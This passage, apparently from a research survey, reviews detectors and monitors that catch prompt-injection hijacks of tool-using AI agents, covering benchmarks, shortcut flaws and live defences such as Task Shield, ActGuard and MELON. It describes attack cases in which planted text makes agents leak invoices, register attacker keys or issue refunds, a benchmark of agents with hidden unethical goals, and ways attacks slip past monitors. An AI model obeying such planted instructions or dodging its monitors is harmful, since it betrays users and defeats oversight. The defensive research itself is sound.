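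### How DriftNet reads a run

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small neural network on AgentDrift. It processes a recorded run in four stages:

1. It writes each step as a line of text with the tool's name, the agent's thought, the arguments and the result. An existing language model for comparing sentences turns that line into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. This model is frozen, meaning that training on AgentDrift does not change it.
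2. It adds four numbers that compare the arguments with the user's contacts. Three describe the email addresses in the call, including whether any is outside the user's contacts and organisation. The fourth records whether there is an outside web address.
3. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, reads the whole sequence of steps. It has fewer than two million adjustable parameters. Because it can relate every step to every other, earlier or later, it can connect a hijacked action with the tool result that caused it.
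4. The network produces two outputs. One is the probability that the run contains a hijack, and the other is a label for every step.

In the invoice example, the four contact numbers would all be zero at step 3, where the agent only opens a message. They would change at step 4, when the agent forwards the invoices to an unknown address. The planted sentence would reach DriftNet only through the 768 numbers for step 3.

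Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested the network once, on 1,722 runs whose tasks did not appear in the training data. They also retrained the crude detector on the same data. The table gives the share of runs that each flagged:

| Kind of run | Runs in the test | Crude detector | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
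| Benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |

DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.983. F1 combines precision with the share of hijacked runs caught, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. DriftNet also located the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 of its errors, which were 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms. Eight of the missed attacks were delayed executions. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so the fault probably lay in the data. In most of the missed attacks, the agent also did something that involved no outside recipient, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder. Several of the false alarms came from web agents that had visited an unfamiliar site, as web agents normally do.

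DriftNet made nearly all its errors with high confidence, giving 11 of the 12 missed attacks a probability below 0.12 and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99. Moving the alarm threshold would therefore fix very few of these errors, and an operator shouldn't read the output as the actual probability that the agent is working for an attacker.

### Shortcuts in the data

The network may have done this well on invented data just by recognising quirks in how Llama writes hijacks, rather than by recognising hijacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain looked for such quirks themselves and found several.

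The runs often repeat details. Of the planted instructions, 29% name an address at the fictitious domain ext-audit.com, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this mainly to the single worked example they gave the model for each kind of run, which it kept imitating.

The position of the attack is also predictable. All the runs are short (3 to 11 steps), and the planted text is at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in nearly all partial hijacks and delayed executions. Someone who knew only which pattern a run followed could therefore name the injection point in about 95% of attacked runs, which makes DriftNet's 98.7% much less impressive.

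The third quirk is accidental: a user's identity can reveal whether a run was attacked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated the different kinds of run in parallel jobs, and in four of the five domains most jobs created their own users. A user, along with their employer and contacts, might therefore appear only in hijacked runs. A lookup using only the user's identity could tell attacked runs from the rest 86% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. In the email domain, where all the jobs shared the same users, the lookup was right only 48% of the time.

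On the data that DriftNet used, the lookup reached 87%. The four contact numbers don't identify the user, but the text of the steps contains names and addresses, so DriftNet could have used this shortcut. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that a user's identity can't explain how the network finds the right step within a run, though the predictable positions might partly explain it.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the identity problem by splitting the data so that no user appeared in both training and test. They found no measurable drop in any of the 25 combinations of detector and split they compared. Identity therefore seems to matter less than the lookup suggests, but they found a larger problem in their next test.

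A detector trained only on counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words scored an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random unattacked one, where 0.5 is guessing. One of the detector's most useful words was "2026", which appears in 74% of benign training runs, 85% of resisted attacks and 5% of successful attacks. Removing all the digits made almost no difference, because many other words also distinguished the kinds of run. Each kind came from its own template, which affected the wording throughout the text.

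The word counter ignores the order of the steps and still separates the classes in AgentDrift almost perfectly. This disproves, for AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's claim that a program must read the steps in sequence to detect nearly half the attacks, which they had inferred from the failures of their crude detector. DriftNet may well use the sequence, but we can't tell from its score.

### What happened on runs from real models

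A better test is to run detectors trained on AgentDrift on data from another source. Abbasi and colleagues did this with recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real language models carry out tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace while tool results contain planted instructions. The recordings included 2,294 runs with a successful attack and 392 with no attack.

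DriftNet's code and weights were not public, so the test used a version rebuilt from its description, without the agent's thoughts. This version scored 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 after training on AgentDojo itself, so its recordings did contain something to learn, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift didn't apply there.

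The AlignmentCheck prompt, which needs no training, scored 0.93 on the same recordings with either Llama or Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift the Llama version scored only 0.86, well below the word counter. A ranking based on AgentDrift alone would therefore have put the most transferable method near the bottom. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped it there. With Llama as the judge, most of its alarms would still be false if only 2% of runs contained attacks.

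The rebuilt DriftNet also did poorly within AgentDrift on a domain it had not been trained on. After training on the other four domains, it caught only 35% of attacks on banking agents at a fixed threshold. It still ranked attacked banking runs above most others, but its scores had shifted so far that the threshold no longer separated the two groups well.

Attackers could exploit some of the shortcuts. Tool results in AgentDrift's attacked runs tend to be short, and several detectors had learned to treat short results as a sign of an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each planted message, the rebuilt DriftNet's detection rate fell from 80% to 53%, and another network's fell from 68% to zero. Attackers can write longer messages too, though Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether agents would still obey the padded ones.

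Recordings of real models have shortcuts as well. Five fixed phrases appear in almost every AgentDojo run with an attack and in none without one, so a detector can score 0.998 by searching for them. The phrases are nearly as common in attacks that failed, so this detector would be recognising attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports another shortcut in single steps taken from AgentDojo. A lookup based only on the tool's name recognised unsafe steps with an F1 of 0.90, but its F1 was 0.50 in a domain that was not used to build it.

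Demirkiran and Ernstberger also checked whether superficial changes affect language models that act as monitors. AgentDojo's attacks put the planted text between a pair of tags. When they changed the tags to say that the content was untrusted, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 17 percentage points fewer of the safe steps. When they replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes, it blocked 23 points more of them. It blocked every unsafe step in both cases. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, but an operator can't assume that a monitor's false-positive rate will stay the same when the log is written differently.

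Synthetic runs can still be useful for training. *ATBench* (2026) trained a small language model on 2,000 synthetic runs of its own, and the model became better at judging the safety of real agent records from a different benchmark. Those records cover many kinds of unsafe behaviour besides hijacking. The result suggests that AgentDrift's failure to transfer is at least partly due to how uniform its runs are. More generators and more varied templates might fix this.

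### Learning the look of a hijack

DriftNet learns from labelled examples what hijacked runs look like and checks whether a new run resembles them. It does not infer a goal, and it has no candidate goals or model of how an agent would pursue one.

DriftNet's input is the steps and the comparison with the user's contacts, but not the user's request, so it gets information about the task only indirectly, from the agent's thoughts and actions. Suppose one user asks for a summary of the invoices, and another asks the agent to send them to a new outside accountant. If both agents forward the invoices to the same unknown address, DriftNet can distinguish the two cases only by what the agents wrote or read during the run. Under inverse planning, the same action would be very improbable for the first user and expected for the second.

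Learning from examples has a major advantage, because nobody has to guess what the attacker wants. A trained detector could flag the freezing of a bank card simply because the step follows a suspicious message. But this approach depends on future hijacks resembling past ones, and the AgentDojo results show that it can fail badly when they don't.

AlignmentCheck is closer to goal recognition. It compares each action with the user's request and checks whether another goal would explain the action better, but it relies on a language model's judgement and doesn't calculate plans or likelihoods. Its success on AgentDojo fits the idea that comparing actions with the user's goal carries over to new settings better than relying on learned surface features, though Abbasi and colleagues caution that their experiment can't show that this is why it succeeded.

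AgentDrift can't test whether a program names the attacker's goal correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain assigned each attack one of six types of goal, such as stealing data or causing direct harm, but Llama often didn't follow the assigned type. The agent sent something to an outside recipient in 57% of the attacks meant to steal data, and in 47% to 54% of the attacks in each of the other categories. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore advise against using the assigned types as correct answers.

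### Predicting harm from an unfinished run

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet only on complete runs, where it could use later steps to interpret earlier ones. They suggest that it could also score a run as it grows. Several benchmarks measure how early a monitor can detect a problem during a run. *StepShield* (2026) scores monitors on how soon they raise an alarm after a coding agent first goes wrong. *PASTABench* (2026) and *StepSafe* (2026) both focus on the period between the first sign of risk and the last moment at which stopping the agent still helps. In the invoice example, this period lasts from when the agent opens the second invoice until it forwards the messages.

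*PreAct-Bench* (June 2026) sets a harder task, in which the monitor has to predict where a run is heading. It contains 1,000 short runs. Half are by an agent with a hidden unethical objective, and the benchmark cuts these off before the first openly unethical step. In one example, an agent that manages university admissions publishes criteria, changes the weights in a scoring scheme and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is normal procedure, but together they prepare the agent to select favoured candidates in advance.

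People averaged an F1 of 0.91 on this task, although the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and Gemma3-27B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 0.84. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0.67. Three models built to filter unsafe content scored between 0.18 and 0.26, because they detect openly harmful content and these runs had none yet.

GPT-5.4 and Gemma had similar scores but made very different errors, which matters for a monitor that can stop an agent's work. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical runs but raised almost no false alarms. Gemma missed only 14%, but its published figures imply that it also flagged about 14% of the ethical runs.

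Most models did much worse when they were given fewer steps. Gemma's average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.26 when it was given only the first 40% of the steps before the openly unethical one. GPT-4o was an exception, since its scores rose with fewer steps. This is hard to explain as foresight, and GPT-4o may have been responding to something else in the text.

Letting a model reason before answering usually lowered its score. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 0.80 to 0.59. Its written reasoning often examined each step separately and found it acceptable, or trusted a step because it followed an official procedure. A monitor that checks whether each action could be legitimate will often approve every step of a run.

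The runs in *PreAct-Bench* are also synthetic, generated by GPT-5-mini, and have only 5 to 10 steps. They differ from hijacks because the agent has its hidden objective from the start, and its early steps can hint at what is coming. A hijacked agent works for the user until it reads the planted instruction, so its earlier actions can't reveal the new goal. In 84% of AgentDrift's attacks, the first hijacked step comes immediately after the injection point. In those cases, a monitor that watches only the agent's actions gets no warning before that step.

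## Live tests of monitors that check each action against the user's task

To prevent a hijack, a monitor has to judge each tool call the agent proposes before the program runs it. The best way to test such a monitor is live, with an agent in a simulated environment, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Several studies replay old recordings instead, which costs less but means researchers have to guess how the agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

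### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of this work uses AgentDojo, which also supplied the recordings that detectors trained on AgentDrift failed on. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases. In the standard attack, a tool result contains a message, written as if it came from the user, saying that the agent must do another task before the original one.

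The benchmark has three measures:

- Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Ordinary code computes all three measures by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The utility measures are necessary because a monitor that blocks every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing the user's task.

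Against GPT-4o, the standard attack succeeded in 48% of cases overall and 92% of Slack cases. A simple defence, the tool filter, cut the overall figure to 7.5%. Before the agent reads anything, a model picks the tools that the user's task needs, and the agent gets only those. This works well when the user's task only requires reading something and the attack requires sending something. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The filter also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something.

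### Testing only the user's goal

Like the tool filter, the monitors in this section work out what the agent may do from the user's request, and most of them check each call against the result. In goal-recognition terms, they test one hypothesis, the user's goal, and have no model of the attacker's goal. A posterior over one goal would be meaningless, so these monitors check whether the user's goal could justify the call.

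An improbable action can still belong to the set of permitted actions, since permission to read invoices covers every invoice. The check doesn't require guessing what an attacker might want, and it can also catch an overeager agent that sends the invoices to a bookkeeper without being asked. The drawback is that it can't distinguish a hijack from a legitimate action missing from the set.

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early monitor of this kind. A language model extracts the instructions in the user's messages and stores them as goals. It then extracts instructions from the agent's messages and the tool results, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction or tool call contributes to each goal. If a call's scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent what the user wanted. In the invoice example, it could stop the theft when the planted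 sentence arrives or when the agent tries to forward the messages.

With GPT-4o as both agent and monitor, attack success fell from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent completed 70% of user tasks under attack, up from 50%, and 73% without an attack, up from 69%. An email with the summary that goes to the accountant but also copies in the attacker could still score above the zero threshold and be allowed, because it contributes to the user's goal. Attack success remained highest in banking, at 6.3%, perhaps because many of the user's own tasks there involve payments.

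A later test was less favourable. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 defences live on AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Their version of Task Shield cut attack success from 13.3% to 0.8%, but the agent completed only 57.5% of attack-free tasks, down from 80%, and tasks took nearly four times as long. The model and implementation both differed from the original, so the utility gain that Jia and colleagues found may not carry over to other agents.

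Chen and colleagues also wrote attacks for specific combinations of defences. Task Shield combined with a filter that removes commands from tool results stopped every standard attack, but 11% of the tailored attacks succeeded, compared with 44% against an undefended agent. When Chen and colleagues had a language model search for attacks, the ones it found often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details.

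### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Task Shield calls a model for every message. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, put most of the model's work at the start of the task:

1. GPT-5.2 receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes an intent graph. Each node is a step in the task, with the tools it permits and any limits on their arguments. Links between nodes show which steps must come first. The average graph has 3.5 steps and permits about four tools, out of 11 to 28 available. Writing it takes about 3.6 seconds.
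2. A fixed program compares every call with the graph. It blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or an earlier step is incomplete, and flags a call whose arguments break a limit. This takes about 5.7 microseconds.
3. A reasoning model reviews the blocked and flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the doubtful call, but no tool results. It can also run small checks, such as whether a recipient's name appears in the request. A review takes about 3.6 seconds.

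In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to know who else is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an outside address, and the recorded agent obeyed it. The program would have blocked the email because the graph for this task permits only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit replayed recordings of GPT-4o and counted an attack as stopped if the program would have flagged its first malicious call. By this measure, attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but 40% of attack-free tasks were flagged at least once. Many of these flags were for harmless lookups, so Shavit tried letting the agent freely read the user's own mail, files and calendar. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the monitor misses the first call that could do harm. The flagged tasks include the blocked ones.

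| Checks | Attack success | Attack-free tasks flagged | Attack-free tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6% | 16% | 16% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 33% | 16% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40% | 31% |
| Tools, with free lookups | 9.6% | 9% | 9% |
| Tools and arguments, with free lookups | 4.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Tools, arguments and order, with free lookups | 2.0% | 32% | 23% |

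Exempting lookups from the checks did not weaken security here, because nearly every attack did its damage by sending or changing something. But an agent that fetches a web page can leak data in the address it requests. When Shavit also exempted the tool for fetching web pages, attack success under the full set of checks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

For the version that checks tools and arguments with free lookups, the reasoning model approved none of the 226 flagged harmful calls, but it approved only 7 of the 28 flagged legitimate ones, so three quarters of the false flags remained.

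This design is weakest against attacks that change only an argument. The graph restricts an argument only if the request determines its value, and 61% of the steps have no restrictions on arguments. If the user asks the agent to send a summary to "my accountant", the agent has to look up the address, so the graph doesn't restrict the recipient and a planted "new address" would pass.

The tool filter is a strong alternative to the graph. On the same tasks, it let 6.5% of attacks succeed without reducing the number of attack-free tasks the agent completed. These figures come from live runs, whereas the graph's come from a replay, which has to assume that a blocked agent neither finds another route to the attacker's goal nor recovers and finishes the user's task. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the graph is better. A live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent could not show which was better, because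 none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence. The standard attack therefore appears to be a poor test of how well a monitor would protect a newer agent.

Shavit also tested detectors that learn how a particular user's agent normally behaves from its mix of tools, arguments and timing. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught between 7% and 12% of hijacked calls, while the graph check, which compares each call with the current request, caught 76%.

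### Predicting one step ahead

A plan written in advance works badly when the agent has to discover what to do along the way. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark than AgentDojo, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, and it includes legitimate instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the tool filter kept attack success on AgentDyn to 6%, but the agent completed only 5% of user tasks under attack.

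Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, therefore had the agent predict only its next step. Each time it chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might use next. Without an attack, these predictions were correct 72% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while plans for the whole task were correct only 16% of the time.

ActGuard uses the prediction as a reference and does not forbid other tools. If the agent proposes an unexpected tool, ActGuard looks for the text that might have caused the change. It retrieves the five passages from earlier tool results that are most relevant to the call and hides each in turn. A small language model estimates how the probabilities of the proposed tool $f$ and the expected tool $f_0$ change when passage $s$ is missing from the history $H$. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score is

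$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \log\frac{P(f_0 \mid H)}{P(f_0 \mid H \setminus s)}$$

Suppose the planted sentence raises the probability of forwarding the invoices from 0.002 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of opening the next one from 0.9 to 0.4. The score is then 5.5 + 0.8 = 6.3 nats. The score resembles the likelihood ratio in inverse planning, but it compares the agent's behaviour with and without a passage instead of under two goals. It is also related to the methods that re-run the agent, but needs less compute.

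If the proposed tool is expected, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the text of the arguments to find where an address or command came from. Whether or not the tool is expected, a second model, the verifier, reads the suspicious passages and decides whether they contain an injection. ActGuard hides any that do, and the agent chooses again.

In live runs on AgentDyn with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, attack success fell from 51.1% to 2.1%. The agent completed 47.5% of user tasks under attack, up from 35.4%, and 48.3% without an attack, up from 46.7%. Each task took 106 seconds instead of 54. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier instead of GPT-5-mini, attack success was slightly lower, at 1.6%, but the agent completed only 24% of tasks under attack because the verifier hid more legitimate text.

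The argument search was the most important part. In the tests on everyday tasks, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with the search and 24.5% without it. Checking tool names alone would therefore miss many hijacks.

ActGuard could miss attacks that the agent carries out after a delay. Its prediction predates the planted text only if the agent acts on that text immediately. If the agent waits a step, the next prediction comes after the agent has read the text and might list the attacker's tool as expected. ActGuard would then rely on tracing the call's arguments, and a call such as "clear memory" has none. Because the verifier looks for instructions, it could also miss a false account number in an otherwise normal bill.

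### Tracing where each argument came from

An attacker can word a planted instruction in countless ways, but the address or account number that the attacker wants the agent to use usually has to come from text that an outsider wrote. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, built a monitor on this observation. For every argument, the agent has to report whether the value came from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the contacts, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming email. The monitor then checks each call that could change something, using up to three layers:

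1. A classifier looks at the sources of the arguments and at the preceding calls, and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear calls, a program looks up the recipients, accounts and similar values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It reads the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted text, and decides whether the value came from ordinary content, such as the body of a bill, or from a passage that gives orders.

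In one test environment, some users want the agent to email a contact, Lily White, while in other runs an attacker does. A plain list of approved addresses either lets the attack through or blocks the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the two because in the attack her address comes from a tool result and the user never asked for an email.

The classifier is trained on recordings of both attacks and legitimate runs, so this design does include a rough model of what hijacks look like. But it doesn't depend much on how the planted instructions are worded. When Sequeira and Iqbal tried three styles of planted instruction, the monitor blocked between 91% and 92% of the successful attacks in each.

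The monitor's developers tested it by replaying recorded runs. On their own benchmark of 5,380 runs, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It sent only 3.1% of actions to the language model, which takes 1.2 seconds per call, so the average delay was less than a tenth of a second per run.

On runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Sequeira and Iqbal's monitor allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but they built its rules from the same runs they tested it on. On runs kept out of the fitting, a version with hand-designed rules allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks. A version with a trained classifier allowed only 69.1% and blocked 91.2%, probably because it had just 126 legitimate runs to learn from.

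With a carefully tuned prompt, the language model alone did about as well as the whole system on the paper's own benchmark, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a basic prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The other two layers make the monitor much faster and less dependent on the prompt.

Agent-Sentry misses attacks that only change the agent's answer, because these require no tool call. It can also miss a realistic fake invoice, because the attacker's account number is then part of the ordinary content. The agent reports its own sources, so a hijacked agent might misreport them. The monitor checks some of these reports against the text, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

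### Reconstructing a hijack afterwards

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to investigate an attack after it has happened, not to block it. An investigator gives AgentTracer the log and one suspicious call, and it works backwards to find the planted text and the other hijacked calls.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Instructions planted on the download page lead the agent to register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify an account and clear its own memory, all while continuing with the upload. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory would not know to revoke the key.

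AgentTracer first finds the user request that preceded the suspicious call. It then groups the calls by intent, using the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which piece of information led to which call. From the request and a set of general rules about operations, it builds a description of what the user authorised and checks each call on three points:

- The action must be one that the task needs, or a supporting step such as finding a file before sending it.
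- The target, such as a recipient or repository, must be within the user's request.
- The call must meet any constraints, such as a spending limit or "send only the summary".

It traces the unauthorised calls back from the suspicious call to their origin. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, it reports an injection. If they don't, it attributes the action to a misunderstanding or an error by the agent. This separates a hijacked agent from an overeager one, a distinction the live monitors are not designed to make.

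Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer by hiding logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. On average, it recognised 97% of the attacks as injections and found the exact injection point in 94%. On average, 94% of the calls it reported as part of an attack were part of one. On a separate sample, injection-point accuracy fell from 91% to 64% when a language model's direct judgement replaced the structured description of the user's authority.

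In 100 runs without attacks, the authorisation check wrongly marked 13 legitimate links between calls (3.5%) as unauthorised. It also marked 25 links where the agent had departed from the user's request. A live monitor built on this check would therefore have stopped more genuine deviations than legitimate actions in these runs, although none of the deviations were hijacks.

AgentTracer needs the agent's recorded reasoning, and it doesn't cover actions hidden inside a script or attacks that lead to no tool call. Yao and colleagues report its running time and token use only relative to having a model analyse the whole log, which took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

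### Reading untrusted text

| Monitor | Reads untrusted text | What it judges | When the request leaves out a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Yes | Each instruction and call | A model scores whether the call helps |
| Intent graphs | Only text copied into arguments | Each call, and optionally the order | The argument stays unrestricted |
| ActGuard | Yes | Each call, against a one-step prediction | The prediction changes as the agent learns more |
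| Agent-Sentry | Short excerpts, for few calls | Each call, with earlier calls as context | A model checks what kind of text supplied the value |
| AgentTracer | Yes, after the event | Chains of calls | A file named by the user may supply the detail |

A monitor that never reads tool results, such as Anthropic's for Claude Code, is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but it can't verify why the agent chose a particular recipient. Chen and colleagues show how this can block legitimate work. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a message to the Slack channel with the most members. The agent reads the membership lists and correctly picks "general", but Task Shield blocks the message because it received no evidence for that choice. Task Shield allowed the message when Chen and colleagues gave it the lists, and blocked it again when they removed only the lists.

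Planted text could also hijack the monitor. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a line that told ActGuard's verifier to call the passage harmless, and attack success did not rise. That is encouraging, but the attempt was fairly direct. A monitor that doesn't read tool results is still at some risk, because the agent may copy an attacker's words into a tool call's arguments. Shavit did not test attacks designed to exploit this.

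### Single calls and sequences

All the live monitors judge one call at a time, which suits hijacks that consist of a single action. Also checking the order of calls brought little benefit. Without free lookups, Shavit's ordering check lowered attack success by about two percentage points but raised the share of attack-free tasks flagged by 7.5 points, because agents that haven't been hijacked often take the right actions in an unexpected order.

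Sequences of calls are more useful once the run is over. AgentTracer recovered 90% of the hijacked calls when Yao and colleagues linked calls by intent, but 59% when they linked them only by time, because the agent had alternated between the user's task and the attacker's. A live monitor has only the calls made so far, and if each one is permissible for the user's task, the monitor has little basis for stopping any of them.

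### Vague requests

Users often leave the details of a task to a document, as in "pay the bill in bill.txt". AgentTracer lets the file supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. If the bill also contained an instruction to change the account password, following it would be unauthorised. If the user asks the agent to set up a system according to a manual, the manual may define the steps, but a spreadsheet mentioned in the manual may supply only data.

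None of these rules helps much if the attacker changes the account number in the bill. The user asked the agent to pay whoever the bill names, so the payment fits the user's goal. An intent graph would leave the account unrestricted, and AgentTracer would treat it as authorised. Agent-Sentry would detect that the number is new, but its language model would probably allow the payment if the bill looked normal. To catch the change, the monitor would need information from outside the run, such as the account the supplier used last month.

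Sequeira and Iqbal argue that AgentDojo and AgentDyn exaggerate this problem, because their requests leave every sensitive detail to a document, whereas a real user would usually give at least one, such as the account number. They wrote their own benchmark in which more requests include such a detail. When they fitted Agent-Sentry to that benchmark and tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked at least 91% of attacks, but it allowed only 64% of legitimate runs with the trained classifier and 79% with the rules. Such a monitor therefore blocks much more legitimate work when users phrase their requests less precisely.

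## Experiments that re-run the agent to find out what caused an action

A live monitor compares each call with the user's request, but this comparison may not show what caused the call. If a user asks the agent to deal with the month's invoices, the agent might forward them to an outside address as part of the job or because of a planted sentence. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that observation alone cannot establish which source an action depends on.

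An operator can test what caused a tool call by re-running the agent. The operator restores the agent to the moment before the call, changes what the user told it or what it read, and checks whether it makes the same call again. Inverse planning needs a model of how an agent with each goal would act, and the worked examples so far used invented probabilities. A re-run uses the agent itself instead of that model.

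Re-runs can also help an investigator find the step that caused a harmful action. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step. The responsible step can be hard to identify from a transcript; on one benchmark of agent failures, the best accuracy was about 14%.

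### Hiding the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's task and see whether the agent makes the same call without it. If it does, the content was enough to produce the call. MELON works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next call as usual, and MELON holds it back.
2. MELON gives the same model all the tool results so far as one text, without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. The task is now to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
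3. MELON stores every tool call that the model makes in this masked run.
4. It compares the held call with the stored calls by similarity of meaning. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent.

In the invoice example, the masked run would process the planted sentence and forward the messages, which matches the agent's own call. If the agent had ignored the sentence, the masked run would still have forwarded the messages, but the agent would have made no matching call and could carry on. MELON can therefore distinguish a failed injection from a hijack. It keeps the masked run's calls for the rest of the task because that run tends to follow the planted instruction immediately, while the agent may finish some of the user's work first.

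With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, MELON reduced the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. The most effective attack, which poses as a message from the user, succeeded 1% of the time, down from 51%. But the agent completed only 68% of attack-free tasks, down from 80%. Under the most effective attack it completed 33%, down from 54%, because MELON ends the run when it detects a hijack. A version that also repeats the user's request after every tool result completed 76% of tasks without an attack and 52% under the most effective one. The masked run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, though it can run in parallel with the agent.

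Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 73% worked through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the agent used information it already had, while the masked run fetched it again, so the two runs' tool calls did not match.

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof covers a version that repeats the masked run with many different neutral tasks and averages the results. If the average similarity is 0.3 for honest calls and 0.7 for hijacked ones, 100 masked runs with a threshold of 0.5 limit each error rate to about 0.03%. This assumes the runs err independently, but the agent reads the same text in every run, so a bill that triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger it in most of the others.

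### Weakening what the agent read

Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, queries the same model again with the same request and past actions but with rewritten tool results. An auxiliary model turns structured data into plain prose and second-person instructions into third-person reports. For example, an order to forward the invoices becomes a statement that the email asks for them to be forwarded. A stricter setting also weakens arguments of the form "because of this, do that". The rewriting should keep the facts available to the agent while reducing the pressure to act on them.

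AttriGuard allows a call if the second query produces a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If the second query doesn't produce a call to that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. After a block, the agent gets an empty result with a warning and can continue working.

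He and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes call $c$ after reading the original content, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when the content supplies facts but no extra pressure to act. With the earlier probabilities for forwarding the invoices (0.5 and 0.002), the result is again 5.5 nats. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on whether the call appears in a single re-run.

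The re-run keeps the agent's past actions fixed because two runs that start out the same soon diverge for harmless reasons. The agent continues to work from the original content. When it worked only from the rewritten version, no attack succeeded, but it completed 54% of tasks under attack, compared with 67% under the normal design.

They tested AttriGuard and MELON on the same AgentDojo tasks, after excluding attacks that work only through text and tasks that hand the decision entirely to outside content:

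| Agent and defence | Attack-free tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 58% | 43% | 16.9% | 11 |
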